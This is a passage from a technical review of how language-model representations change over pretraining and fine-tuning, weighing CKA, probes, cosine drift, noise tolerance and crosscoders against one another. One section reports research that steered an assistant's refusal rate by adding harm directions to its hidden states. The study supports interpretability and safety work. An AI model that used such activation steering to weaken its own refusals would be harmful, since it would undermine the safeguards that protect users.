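where *D* is the original effective dimension. With an effective dimension of 10, deleting a component with 1% of the variance gives a CKA of 0.9995. Such a component can still carry a perfectly readable concept if the texts vary little along it for other reasons.

The square in this formula is specific to CKA. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* proves that a change to one principal component affects CKA in proportion to the square of that component's variance. A similarity score based on the nuclear norm, which Procrustes distance also uses, depends on the variance only linearly. When sentiment is deleted, that score is √0.9, or about 0.95, so it shows the loss more clearly than CKA, but it still doesn't show which concept was lost.

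### Stretching: CKA falls but the classifiers still work

Now suppose the hidden states change from [*a*, *b*] to [*a*, 10*b*], so the sentiment entry becomes ten times as large and the language entry stays the same. Classifiers that predict language from the sign of the first entry and sentiment from the sign of the second are still perfectly accurate. But CKA between the two checkpoints is only 0.71, because the inner products at the second checkpoint depend almost entirely on sentiment.

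Stretching sentiment further would lower CKA only to 1/√2, or about 0.707, because language and sentiment each had half of the original variance. CKA can fall much further when there are more directions. If the hidden states vary equally along 50 directions and the variance along one of them grows without limit, CKA approaches 1/√50, or about 0.14.

Davari and colleagues' experiment, in which they moved one class of images away from the rest, is an example of a more general result. They proved that if a linear classifier can separate two classes, one class can be moved any distance while the same classifier still separates them by the same margin, even though CKA generally falls. They also pointed out that the movement doesn't affect the next layer if that layer's weights are at right angles to it.

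Old classifiers stay accurate after stretching only if they give no weight to the direction that grows. Suppose a classifier for language has weights of (1, 0.2) because the training texts were slightly unbalanced. It is 100% accurate on [*a*, *b*], where its scores are *a* + 0.2*b*. On [*a*, 10*b*] its scores are *a* + 2*b*, which always have the sign of *b*, so its accuracy for language falls to 50%.

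### Rotation: CKA is 1 but an old classifier fails

The quarter turn from [3*a*, *b*] to [−*b*, 3*a*] leaves all inner products the same, so CKA is 1. But it changes the result of a frozen probe, which a researcher trains at one checkpoint and applies unchanged at another. The sentiment probe trained at the first checkpoint has weights (0, 1), so its scores are *b* there and 3*a* at the second checkpoint. At the second checkpoint it therefore sorts the texts by language and gets two of the four right, which is chance.

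A refitted probe, trained afresh at each checkpoint, finds the new weights (−1, 0) and is perfectly accurate. A half turn would change the sign of every score from the frozen probe and reduce its accuracy to 0%. CKA would still be 1, and the refitted probe would still be perfectly accurate.

### Four measures of drift

These cases suggest four measures of how far a representation has drifted between checkpoints: the accuracy of a refitted probe, the accuracy of a frozen probe, the cosine between directions fitted at the two checkpoints, and CKA. The next table gives their values for sentiment in each case. It also includes a shift, which adds the vector (5, 5) to every hidden state of [3*a*, *b*].

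| Change | Refitted probe | Frozen probe | Cosine | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 50% | 50% | Undefined | 0.994 |
| Stretching | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0.71 |
| Quarter turn | 100% | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| Shift | 100% | 50% | 1 | 1 |

After deletion, the difference of means for sentiment is zero, so the cosine is undefined. With real hidden states, noise would make the difference slightly nonzero, and the cosine would measure little besides that noise. After the shift, the frozen probe labels every text favourable because its threshold is out of date, but its AUROC is still 1.

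No measure responds to all four changes, and each leaves something out.

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Refitted-probe accuracy | A concept becoming easier or harder to read | Movement of the concept, and changes unrelated to it |
| Frozen-probe accuracy | A mismatch between the old probe and the new hidden states | Whether the concept has moved or disappeared |
| Cosine between directions | A turn in the concept's direction | Shifts, and changes in the concept's strength |
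| CKA | A new arrangement of the texts along high-variance directions | Rotations, shifts and the loss of low-variance concepts |

If the frozen probe fails and the refitted one succeeds, the concept is still readable, but the old weights or threshold no longer suit it. If both fail, the concept has become harder for a linear probe to read. Refitting could have produced the old weights, so if the frozen probe beats the refitted one on the same held-out texts, there is probably a problem with the refitting, such as too few examples or a poorly chosen penalty.

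Frozen-probe accuracy and the cosine can also disagree. Suppose the class means are six standard deviations apart, the noise is the same in every direction, and training turns the difference of means by 60 degrees. The cosine between the old and new directions falls to 0.5, but the means are still three standard deviations apart along the old direction. With the threshold reset to the midpoint, the frozen probe's accuracy falls only from 99.9% to 93%. If a concept has a large effect on the hidden states, its direction can turn a long way before an old probe stops working.

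Harvey and colleagues also suggest comparing readouts for one chosen target instead of averaging over random ones. For a concept with labels *z*, we compare the scores *Kz* at one checkpoint with the scores *Lz* at the other. In the example, the agreement for sentiment is zero after deletion. If we normalise it by the lengths of the two lists of scores, it is 1 after stretching and after the quarter turn. The comparison is therefore useful alongside CKA when a researcher already has a concept in mind.

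However, the readouts should be fitted on one set of texts and compared on another. When a model has many more dimensions than there are texts, the diagonals of *K* and *L* dominate, and both sets of scores on the texts used for fitting mostly repeat the labels. The scores would then agree closely even if the two representations were unrelated.

### When a cosine across checkpoints is meaningful

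A cosine between directions from two checkpoints is meaningful only if the checkpoints share coordinates, as the quarter turn shows. A researcher can first align the checkpoints with the Procrustes method, which finds the rotation that best maps the old hidden states onto the new ones. The researcher then applies this rotation to the old concept direction and computes the cosine again. In the quarter-turn example, the cosine for sentiment rises from 0 to 1, so sentiment only moved along with everything else. If the cosine stays low after alignment, the concept has moved relative to the rest of the representation. The alignment needs more texts than the model has dimensions, and these should be different from the texts that define the concept.

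The cosine also depends on how precisely the researcher estimates each direction. Suppose a model has 4,096 dimensions with independent noise of variance 1 in each, and the true class means are three standard deviations apart. The true difference then has a squared length of 9, and estimating it as a difference of means from 500 texts per class adds about 16.4 of noise. Two such estimates from separate samples have an expected cosine of about 0.35, even at the same checkpoint. With 5,000 texts per class, the expected cosine rises to about 0.85.

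A cosine of 0.35 between two checkpoints could therefore mean that the direction hasn't changed. To estimate the cosine expected without any change, a researcher can split the texts in half and compare the directions from the two halves at one checkpoint. The comparison across checkpoints should also use a different half at each checkpoint, because directions computed from the same texts would share the peculiarities of that sample, which could raise the cosine.

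Directions fitted to the same random labels at both checkpoints also give a lower reference point for the cosine, and they are a better baseline than random directions. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so a value of 0.2 is well above that baseline. If a few directions have most of the variance at both checkpoints, however, even differences of means for random labels will tend to lie along them. Fitting to random labels shows how much similarity this shared variance produces by itself.

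A probe's weights can change direction when only the covariance has changed, as in the earlier example with two correlated dimensions, so the difference of means is safer for this comparison.

This makes sudden changes in cosine hard to interpret. In the CrystalCoder study of emotions, the cosine between directions from different checkpoints dropped at about the time steering began to work. The direction for anger may have changed, but the cosine could also drop if the whole representation moved or the first principal component began to capture something else. Measuring the cosine for unrelated concepts at the same checkpoints would help distinguish these explanations.

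### Deleting components from BERT

Ding and colleagues tested whether similarity measures respond to the loss of low-variance information. They deleted principal components from the hidden states of BERT's last layer one at a time, starting with the smallest. As they did so, they measured the accuracy of a linear probe for sentiment and the distance between the original and reduced hidden states.

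They counted a distance as large enough to notice if it exceeded the distance between BERT models trained from different random starting points. The variance-weighted form of canonical correlation passed this threshold first and CKA last.

| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Sentiment accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted canonical correlation | About 55% | 75% |
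| Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The probe was originally 80% accurate, and guessing would give 50%. CKA did not detect the change until only about 23 of BERT's 768 components were left. By then, the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

The threshold is demanding for a study of training, because two checkpoints of the same run are usually more alike than two separately trained models, so a researcher might notice a smaller fall in CKA. Ding and colleagues also ran a test that didn't depend on the threshold. They reduced ten separately trained BERT models to 14 different numbers of components, and checked whether the reduced versions farther from the most accurate one had also lost more probe accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.87 for weighted canonical correlation, 0.86 for Procrustes distance and 0.75 for CKA.

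CKA had come first in their test across layers and starting points, so neither result gives a general ranking. Differences between layers probably affect the largest components too, while this test removes the smallest ones first. Procrustes distance did nearly as well as the best measure in both tests. Harvey and colleagues' theory helps to explain its sensitivity. After suitable normalisation, a small Procrustes distance guarantees that readouts agree closely on average, but the distance can still be large when they do, if the difference between the two sets of inner products is spread over many directions.

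Ding and colleagues also looked at behaviour that a probe on ordinary texts wouldn't reveal. They used 100 copies of BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned from the same pretrained model with different random seeds. The copies did about equally well on ordinary sentence pairs, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on pairs designed to expose reliance on shared words. Distances between hidden states for ordinary sentences still predicted some of this variation, with rank correlations of 0.57 for weighted canonical correlation, 0.55 for Procrustes distance and 0.46 for CKA.

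The correlations were much weaker for 100 smaller BERT models that differed in both pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. They were between 0.20 and 0.24 on a test of antonyms and no higher than 0.13 on a test of numerical reasoning. A similarity score for one set of texts may therefore be only weakly related to how models differ on another.

CKA and probe accuracy can also be unrelated when the models differ more widely. *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) compared how well linear probes could predict physical measurements from the activations of eight image models. Across the 28 pairs of models, the rank correlation between CKA and the difference in probe performance was 0.03. Two models with a CKA of 0.88 differed by 0.033 in the share of variance their probes explained, while two with a CKA of 0.41 differed by 0.008. The paper suggests that this is partly because many different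 projections of a 1,024-dimensional space can predict a five-dimensional target equally well.

### The same scores with a different internal organisation

Two networks can also have high CKA and equally good readouts but divide the work among their units differently. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, showed this with small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They trained 20 networks normally and 20 with an extra objective that pushed each hidden unit to specialise in one digit. Both groups were about 98.5% accurate.

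The average CKA relative to the normal networks was 0.976 for both the normal and the specialised networks. Bertram and colleagues then used a measure that compares how the units' responses are related to one another, and it was 0.958 for the normal networks and 0.502 for the specialised ones. The specialised networks also relied on more separate sets of units for different digits and were less accurate on heavily blurred images (28% versus 32%).

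The two measures differ because CKA compares the rows of the activation matrix, which represent inputs, while the other compares the columns, which represent units. Bertram and colleagues also found that small subsets of units could match the readout scores of a whole population. In recordings from mouse retina and visual cortex, about 5% of the neurons, if well chosen, were enough to bring all the standard measures close to their maximum.

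These findings apply less directly to a transformer's hidden states, whose individual dimensions are partly arbitrary because rotating them need not change the model's predictions. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by studying when two networks that solve the same hard task must have matching units. In transformers, its theorems can identify matching attention heads and matching units inside feed-forward steps, but not matching dimensions of the hidden state. A study of internal organisation would therefore need activations from inside the attention and feed-forward steps.

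### The same function with a low CKA

Yamins and Nayebi also prove that two networks can compute exactly the same function and still have a CKA close to zero. Their example uses two uncorrelated features of equal variance. One network has *M* units that compute the first feature and one that computes the second. The other network has one unit for the first feature and *M* for the second. Each network divides the output weight for a repeated feature equally among its copies, so the next layer receives the same input in both cases. CKA between the two sets of units is

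2M / (M² + 1)

CKA is 0.80 with two copies, 0.20 with ten and 0.02 with 100. Having *M* copies of a feature contributes as much to inner products as one unit whose activation is √*M* times as large, so nine copies are equivalent to the case in which language and sentiment swap sizes, where CKA was 0.22. An invertible linear map connects the two sets of units, so an unpenalised probe can read the same information from both.

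The reverse inference, from high CKA to similar activations, is safer. Yamins and Nayebi prove that if CKA is close to 1, some combination of rotation, rescaling and shifting brings the two sets of activations close together, so a linear regression can predict most of one set from the other. But "close" refers to the total squared distance, so a concept with little variance can still be lost. In the deletion example, the best alignment fails to explain only the 10% of the variance that belonged to sentiment.

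A mathematical construction doesn't show how often training produces such cases. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports training language models to have low CKA with each other. Their CKA fell, but their outputs stayed very similar. CKA between the models' gradients for the prediction task, which show how a change in each hidden state would affect the loss, also stayed high. The paper concludes that the models had satisfied the CKA objective without changing what they computed. This experiment, like Davari and colleagues' experiments on image networks, deliberately optimised CKA, so ordinary training may produce less disagreement between CKA and behaviour.

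*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) shows that the range of similarity scores available to networks with the same function grows with their width. But under certain conditions, choosing the network with the smallest weights, or the one with the smallest activations, leaves only one possible arrangement of the inputs, whatever the width. Developers often penalise large weights during training, which pushes models towards the minimum, but a language model may not get close to it, especially at an early checkpoint.

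## What changes during pretraining

Researchers have applied CKA and probes to several models with public pretraining checkpoints. Their results suggest that activations change fastest near the start, but estimates of when this early phase ends range from less than 1% to about 20% of the way through training. These estimates come from different models and from measures that detect different things.

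### How quickly activations approach their final arrangement

Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2024) studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used linear CKA to compare each model's attention and feed-forward outputs at the last checkpoint, step 143,000, with its earlier outputs. The comparison covered the untrained model, the checkpoints from steps 1 to 512, those from steps 1,000 and 3,000, and then one every 10,000 steps until the end of training.

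By 20% of training, or about step 29,000, the average CKA in the largest model was 0.8 for feed-forward outputs and 0.7 for attention outputs. In the two smallest models it was about 0.5. At every model size, early layers approached their final state before late ones. The larger models had higher averages because more of their late layers also converged early, while many layers of the small models reached their final state only near the end of training.

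In the largest model studied by Diehl Martinez and colleagues, much of the final arrangement of activations was in place within the first 20% of training, but the activations were still changing. The paper describes nearly all layers as resembling their final state by then, though a CKA of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees between the two sets of inner products, and 0.7 to 46 degrees. Comparing model sizes also requires a baseline from shuffled rows, because standard CKA gives wider models higher scores when there are few inputs.

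The researchers then looked for a property of the weights that accompanies early convergence. They used effective rank, which measures how evenly a matrix spreads its effect over different directions. If *pₖ* is the *k*-th singular value divided by the sum of all singular values, then

effective rank = exp(−Σₖ pₖ log pₖ)

A matrix with three equal singular values has an effective rank of 3, while one with singular values of 8, 1 and 1 has an effective rank of about 1.9. Diehl Martinez and colleagues divided effective rank by the number of available dimensions for the matrices that write to the hidden state. The resulting proportion settled early in training in the larger models but kept falling in the late layers of the smaller ones.

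A layer counted as converging early if its CKA reached 0.45 within the first 10% of training, and as having a high effective rank if the proportion was at least 0.95 at the end. The table shows the correlation between these two yes-or-no properties across layers.

| Parameters | Attention | Feed-forward |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 160 million | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| 410 million | 0.84 | 0.19 |
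| 1.4 billion | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.73 | 0.11 |

The link between a layer's effective rank and how fast it converges is strong for attention and mostly weak for feed-forward steps. The correlation is perfect in the smallest model, but that model has only six layers. Depth could also explain part of the link, because late layers converge later and, in small models, tend to lose effective rank. Diehl Martinez and colleagues say that their evidence is only correlational and suggest testing whether raising a layer's effective rank makes it converge faster.

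### When linguistic information becomes readable

Most of the change measured by probes happens much earlier. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) studied MultiBERTs, a set of BERT models that other researchers had trained for 2 million steps from five random starting points. The earliest public checkpoint after the untrained model was at step 20,000, when probes for many tasks already scored close to their final values, so they repeated the early part of training and saved 29 checkpoints. In total they probed 290 models for nine tasks, using linear probes that combined all layers with learned weights.

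They scored the probes by F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, averaged over the classes of each task. Scores rose steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, or from 0.05% to 0.5% of training. The tasks then diverged:

| Task | Later progress |
|---|---|
| Parts of speech, topic | Above 90% of final F1 by about step 10,000 |
| Grammatical relations, coreference (which words refer to the same thing) | Slow gains until about step 100,000 |
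| Names of people, places and so on | Still improving after step 100,000 |
| Sentiment, inference between sentences | A second, smaller rise after step 100,000 |

A probe for question answering mostly scored near chance, so it is little evidence of when the model learned the task. In the other tasks, the later gains were mostly in open-ended categories. For example, scores for pronouns and determiners levelled off early, while scores for nouns and the names of people and organisations kept rising.

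Probes on the untrained models already had F1 scores above 60% for parts of speech and coreference, so Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also measured description length relative to the untrained model. Their version counts the bits needed to describe the probe as well as the labels. For parts of speech, the description kept getting shorter after F1 had levelled off, which suggests that the information was still becoming easier to extract.

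The study also compared the probes' weights. A probe for a task with several classes has one weight vector per class, and these vectors span a subspace. The angle between two such subspaces is 0 degrees if they coincide and 90 if they are perpendicular. Between successive checkpoints, the subspaces turned by about 45 degrees during the steep rise and by 5 to 20 degrees near the end of training. Refitting the probes adds some noise to these angles, but the smaller angles near the end suggest that noise alone doesn't explain the earlier 45 degrees.

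The angles don't show whether one task's subspace changed or the whole representation rotated. At the same step, the angles between subspaces from models with different random starting points were above 80 degrees, although their probes performed about equally well. Early in training, all tasks relied mainly on the lower half of the network. They settled at different depths only after about 500,000 steps, with topic lower than sentiment. A probe fixed at one layer could therefore lose accuracy just because the information had become clearer in another.

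### A probe that stops improving after 4,000 steps

Probe accuracy also levels off early in more recent models. Reblitz-Richardson studied the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model at 37 checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps from 0 to 36,000. The probes used averaged token states and 240 minimal pairs of sentences with moral and neutral words. Mean accuracy over the 16 layers was 59% for the untrained model, 94% at step 4,000 and 95% at step 36,000. These checkpoints cover only about 76 billion tokens, compared with 2.2 trillion for the finished model, so they don't show whether accuracy stays flat through most of pretraining.

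Reblitz-Richardson ran the same kind of probe on three other sets of sentence pairs. In one set, the motive or another detail changes whether an action is wrong, such as lying to protect a brother versus lying to humiliate him. The table compares the probes with a classifier that uses only word counts.

| Sentence pairs | Accuracy from word counts | First step with probe accuracy of 70% | Probe accuracy at step 36,000 |
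|---|---|---|---|
| Moral vocabulary | 86% | 1,000 | 96% |
| Sentiment | 80% | 2,000 | 98% |
| Moral context | 63% | 5,000 | 77% |
| Grammatical correctness | 59% | 6,000 | 77% |

The probes passed 70% in exactly the same order as the word-count baselines. The dates may therefore reflect how well individual words predict each concept, not the order in which the model learned the concepts. The lower ceilings for the last two sets are also ambiguous, because averaging the token states discards information about word order. Testing larger models or a different pooling rule could show whether the model or the probe causes these lower ceilings.

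### How much noise can a probe tolerate?

Once a probe's accuracy is close to 100%, it can't show further improvement, so Reblitz-Richardson proposed measuring how much noise it takes to make the probe fail. The procedure adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of the test states and increases σ in steps from 0.1 to 100. The critical noise is the first σ at which accuracy drops below 60%.

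For a linear probe, adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each dimension of a state *h* changes the score *w · h + b* by a random amount with standard deviation σ‖*w*‖. A correctly classified state at a distance *m* from the probe's boundary stays on the correct side with probability Φ(*m*/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If all test states were correctly classified and equally far from the boundary, the critical noise, at which accuracy falls to 60%, would be about four times that distance. The distance can keep growing after accuracy reaches its ceiling.

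The calculation also shows that the scale of the hidden states is a confound. Doubling every hidden state doubles its distance from the boundary, and so doubles the critical noise, even though the arrangement of the texts is the same. Reblitz-Richardson found this problem in the first results. Average critical noise fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000 while accuracy stayed the same, which made the representation look more fragile. At the last checkpoint, late layers also tolerated about seven times as much noise as early ones, but their activations were about eight times as large.

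Reblitz-Richardson then rescaled the activations at each layer and checkpoint to the same typical size and refitted the probes. The ratio between late and early layers fell to about 2. Over the same period, average critical noise rose only slightly, from 13.8 to 15.0 in the rescaled units. For moral vocabulary, the corrected measure therefore changes little after accuracy levels off.

The corrected curve suggests that comparisons between checkpoints at one layer need the correction too, although Reblitz-Richardson argues that the confound affects only comparisons between layers and that raw critical noise is still suitable for comparing checkpoints. Rescaling removed a nearly fourfold decline over time, which it wouldn't have done if each layer's scale had stayed constant during training.

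Critical noise differed between some models with similar probe accuracy. Reblitz-Richardson briefly trained copies of the step-1,000 checkpoint on fables, a book by Darwin, or repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong". Probe accuracy was 74 or 75% in all three. After correction for scale, critical noise was 1.37 for the repeated statements and 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two texts. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between fables and repeated statements was 0.01 to 0.91, so the evidence for an effect is weak.

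### Transfer to new sentence constructions

Given the word-count baselines, the probe for moral context may detect only particular words. Reblitz-Richardson's 200 pairs for this probe come from four constructions, which vary the motive, the target, the consequence or the roles in a situation. In one pair, someone gives the last loaf of bread to a hungry or a wealthy stranger, and in another, someone frees an innocent or a guilty prisoner. A test of this fits a probe on three constructions and applies it to the fourth, which shares almost none of their contrasting words.

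In the finished model, the probe reached 84.8% accuracy on the new construction, compared with 59.8% for the word-count classifier. During early training, its accuracy rose from 55% in the untrained model to 67% at step 2,000 and 78% at step 5,000, then levelled off at about 82% by step 9,000. This curve is more informative than the one for moral vocabulary because it starts near chance and a list of training words can't explain it.

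Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model derives moral value from context, but the probe may only be detecting unpleasant words. A word-count classifier can't represent the similar connotations of "humiliate" and "hurt", but a language model's embeddings can. A probe for unpleasant words could therefore transfer between constructions even if the model didn't combine each word with its context. The test would be stronger if it used averaged word embeddings as a baseline, or included sentences in which the same word makes one action better and another worse.

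### When predictions lag behind the probe

A linear probe can read a concept from a model's representations before the model's predictions reflect it. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning to Read Out* with prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are" instead of "is". In Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model, a probe for whether the subject was singular or plural was almost perfect by step 512, or 0.4% of training, while the model's choice between the two verbs was still at chance. Probes that used only the prompt's tokens or random numbers stayed near chance, so neither word identity nor the probe's capacity explains the result.

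The gap can arise because the model and the probe use different directions. Whether the model predicts "are" or "is" depends on the difference between those two words' rows in the output matrix, while a probe can use whichever direction best separates singular from plural subjects. Early in training, that direction may be almost perpendicular to the difference between the two rows.

He and colleagues tested the output matrix's role by combining hidden states from one checkpoint with the output matrix from another. In Pythia's 1-billion-parameter model, the hidden states from step 256 gave much better next-token predictions with the output matrix from step 1,000 than with the one from step 256. For the verb task in the larger model, however, no intermediate output matrix did better than chance with the hidden states from step 512. Slow change in the output matrix can't be the whole explanation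 there, because the hidden states also had to change before any of these matrices could do better than chance.

They also trained small models with 31 million parameters, varying only the learning rate of the output matrix. A higher rate closed the gap between probe and predictions sooner, but the final losses were nearly the same. This evidence is limited to one run per setting, but it shows that the point in training when a model appears to acquire an ability can depend on how fast its output matrix learns. The lag for verb agreement is much shorter than the delay before steering towards anger worked in CrystalCoder.

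### Directions for harmful requests

In a 2026 technical report, Maruyama and Pace tracked concept directions across 39 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. The harmful prompts fell into seven categories, including violence, financial crime, hate speech and privacy violations, with 1,000 training prompts per category. Each direction was the difference of means between the harmful prompts and harmless ones from another dataset. They used layer 15 throughout because it gave the best AUROC for harm in general in the finished model.

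AUROC on held-out prompts from the same datasets was very high even near the start of training, before the model could have learned what harm is. When a language model rewrote the test prompts with different vocabulary, AUROC at early checkpoints fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some categories. For violence and privacy it stayed near 1 even in the untrained model, so the rewriting had evidently left other cues in place.

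When the harmful and harmless prompts had the same structure, the untrained model scored near chance, and AUROC rose fairly steadily during training. When Maruyama and Pace altered the phrasing of the harmless prompts, the high early scores returned. The directions could therefore separate prompts by sentence form as well as vocabulary.

A control with random training labels gave an average AUROC of 0.51 over 20 repetitions, but individual results varied more at late checkpoints. Directions fitted to random labels tend to follow the largest components, which may happen to separate the real classes well, with either class scoring higher. A single random-label run is therefore a poor baseline.

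The seven directions were similar but not identical. The directions for violence and other crimes were close to the direction for harm in general, and the one for privacy was the furthest from it. This pattern was partly present in the untrained model, changed most in early pretraining and then stayed fairly stable. The seven directions changed at the same times, and so did the average state for harmless prompts. This is consistent with Maruyama and Pace's conclusion that training reshapes the whole representation instead of developing each category separately.

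The design could produce some of this similarity by itself, because every direction includes the same difference between the two datasets. Suppose this common part has length 3, and each category adds a part of length 1 that is orthogonal to the common part and to the parts the other categories add. Any two directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.9, even though the parts specific to each category are unrelated. A change in the common part would also move all seven directions. Using harmless prompts from the same source as the harmful ones would reduce this problem, and measuring directions for unrelated concepts would show how much of the change is general.

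Maruyama and Pace also used directions from one checkpoint as frozen probes at others. Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 worked well throughout pretraining but less well after fine-tuning. Those from about step 80,000 onward worked at later pretraining checkpoints and in the fine-tuned models. These tests used the original prompts, so a stable cue in the vocabulary could explain some of the transfer.

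As a stricter test, the researchers steered the finished assistant by adding directions from six checkpoints to its hidden states. Without steering, the assistant refused about 31% of their mixed set of harmful and harmless prompts. The earliest directions often made its text incoherent, and rescaling them did not give reliable control over refusals. Directions from step 100,000 onward had more predictable effects. Steering towards harm could raise refusals to nearly 100%, while steering away from it reduced them only modestly.

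This experiment shows when a direction becomes usable in the finished model. Unlike the CrystalCoder study, it doesn't show when the earlier model itself could be steered, since an early direction may fail in the finished model only because the coordinates changed during training. Refusal is also an indirect measure of harmfulness, since a model can represent the two separately.

### Matching features with crosscoders

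Crosscoders can track thousands of unlabelled features across checkpoints, whereas CKA gives one score for a whole representation and a probe covers only concepts that a researcher has labelled. A crosscoder extends the sparse autoencoder, a small network that approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Each vector represents a feature, such as plural nouns.

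Researchers could train a separate dictionary for each checkpoint, but then they would have to work out which features correspond. He and colleagues note that this is unreliable, because even dictionaries trained on the same data with different random seeds learn partly different features. A crosscoder instead learns a single list of features for all checkpoints. For a token with hidden state *h꜀* at checkpoint *c*, it computes

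f = σ(Σ꜀ E꜀h꜀ + b)

ĥ꜀ = D꜀f + b꜀

The list *f* gives each feature's activity for this token and is the same for every checkpoint. The function σ sets most of the entries of *f* to zero. Each checkpoint has its own matrix *D꜀*, whose columns are the features' directions at that checkpoint. Training minimises the squared error between *h꜀* and *ĥ꜀*, plus a penalty on each feature's activity multiplied by the length of its direction. If a feature doesn't help at some checkpoint, the penalty pushes its length there towards zero. The lengths therefore show when a feature appears or fades, and the angles show how its direction turns.

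In the earlier example where sentiment disappears from the hidden states, CKA is 0.994. An ideal crosscoder would show a language feature that keeps its length and a sentiment feature that shrinks to zero. After the quarter turn, it would show both features rotated by 90 degrees with their lengths unchanged, while CKA would stay at 1.

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on a middle layer of the 160-million- and 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia models, using 32 checkpoints from across the whole run. Some features were present in the untrained model and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, or 0.7% of the way through training. Features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that help to continue a repeated sequence mostly appeared between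 steps 10,000 and 100,000.

Most of the new features lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Twenty of the 32 checkpoints are from before step 10,000, so 60% of the checkpoints isn't the same as 60% of training. A feature that forms at step 1,000 and lasts until the end is present at 21 checkpoints, or 66%. The result is therefore consistent with many features lasting for nearly the whole run.

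Ge and colleagues also found that feature directions before step 1,000 were almost at right angles to those afterwards, and that they turned more slowly from then on. The sharp turn is hard to interpret because these features had barely begun to form before step 1,000. Their vectors were still very short, so noise could largely determine where they pointed. The slower rotation is better evidence of real movement, though part of it could be a rotation of the whole representation.

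In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders on sets of two or three checkpoints from Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about 1 billion parameters. To link features to behaviour, they estimated how much removing each feature would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb form, then calculated what share of the total effect occurred at each checkpoint.

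Pythia's accuracy on verb agreement rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, then stayed roughly level, but the features the model used for the task kept changing. The table gives three examples from a comparison of checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens.

| Feature responds to | Share at 1 billion | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
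| The word fragment "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Broader grammatical features tended to replace features for particular word fragments. The model apparently reached similar accuracy by partly different means, which can't be detected from its accuracy or a single CKA score. But the shares don't measure how large each effect was, and the estimates rely on gradients instead of removing each feature. People also chose the feature descriptions by looking at examples.

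Crosscoders can also match features wrongly. Ge and colleagues argue that training discourages them from merging unrelated features, because these would be active on different tokens, but they found a few cases in which one concept was split between several features. The choice of checkpoints also affects the results. When He and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the rows of Pythia's output matrix, 24% of its features faded early. This share fell to 0.02% when they left out the checkpoints before step 256.

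### Do the early plateaus agree?

CKA and probes both suggest that the largest changes come early, but the two measures level off at different times. In the Pythia models, the probe for subject number was nearly perfect at 0.4% of training, and many features began to form at about 0.7%. At 20% of training, the average CKA with the final checkpoint was still only 0.7 to 0.8 in the 2.8-billion-parameter model and about 0.5 in the 160-million-parameter model. The difference may be partly because the CKA study measured the outputs of attention and feed-forward steps, while the probes and crosscoders used hidden states. A refitted probe can also stay accurate while the rest of the representation changes a great deal.

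Either plateau could be an artefact. A probe's accuracy can level off because the labels are easy to predict from a few words, and it can't rise much above 95% whatever the model learns later. CKA can level off because a few high-variance directions have settled, even if many weaker ones are still changing. Extreme activations that form early and persist would have this effect. But they can't explain the Pythia result in every layer, because a shared component with 90% of the variance would have kept CKA at 0.98 or higher.

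In OLMo-2, corrected noise tolerance also stayed flat and accuracy on new constructions levelled off by step 9,000, which is evidence that the probe plateau is partly real. Both results cover only moral language and the first few percent of training. But in BERT, description length kept improving after F1 had levelled off, and in Pythia, the features behind verb agreement kept changing after accuracy had stopped rising. An early plateau in probe scores therefore doesn't show that a model has finished learning about a concept.

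A direct comparison would measure debiased CKA and the description length of probes on the same hidden states at the same checkpoints. It would compute CKA with and without the first token of each text, and test the probes on new kinds of text. If CKA without first tokens kept rising while description length stayed flat, the model would probably be rearranging information other than the probed concept. If description length kept falling while CKA stayed flat, the concept would be becoming easier to read along directions with too little variance to affect CKA.

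## What changes during fine-tuning

In 2020, researchers found that fine-tuning BERT mostly changed its upper layers. CKA shows a similar pattern in newer language models. But the weights of the layer whose hidden states change most may not have changed much, and the task may not depend on that layer.

### Where the hidden states change

In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B. They used six datasets, two each for sentiment classification, question answering and English-to-French translation. They computed CKA between the original and fine-tuned models at every layer, using the hidden states of individual tokens.

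For every model and task, including translation, roughly the last tenth of the layers changed most, which is about three layers in Llama-2-7B and one in GPT-2 Small. Li and colleagues give a range of 0.7 to 0.9 for these layers, and these figures appear to be the CKA scores themselves. If so, even the layers that changed most kept much of their original arrangement.

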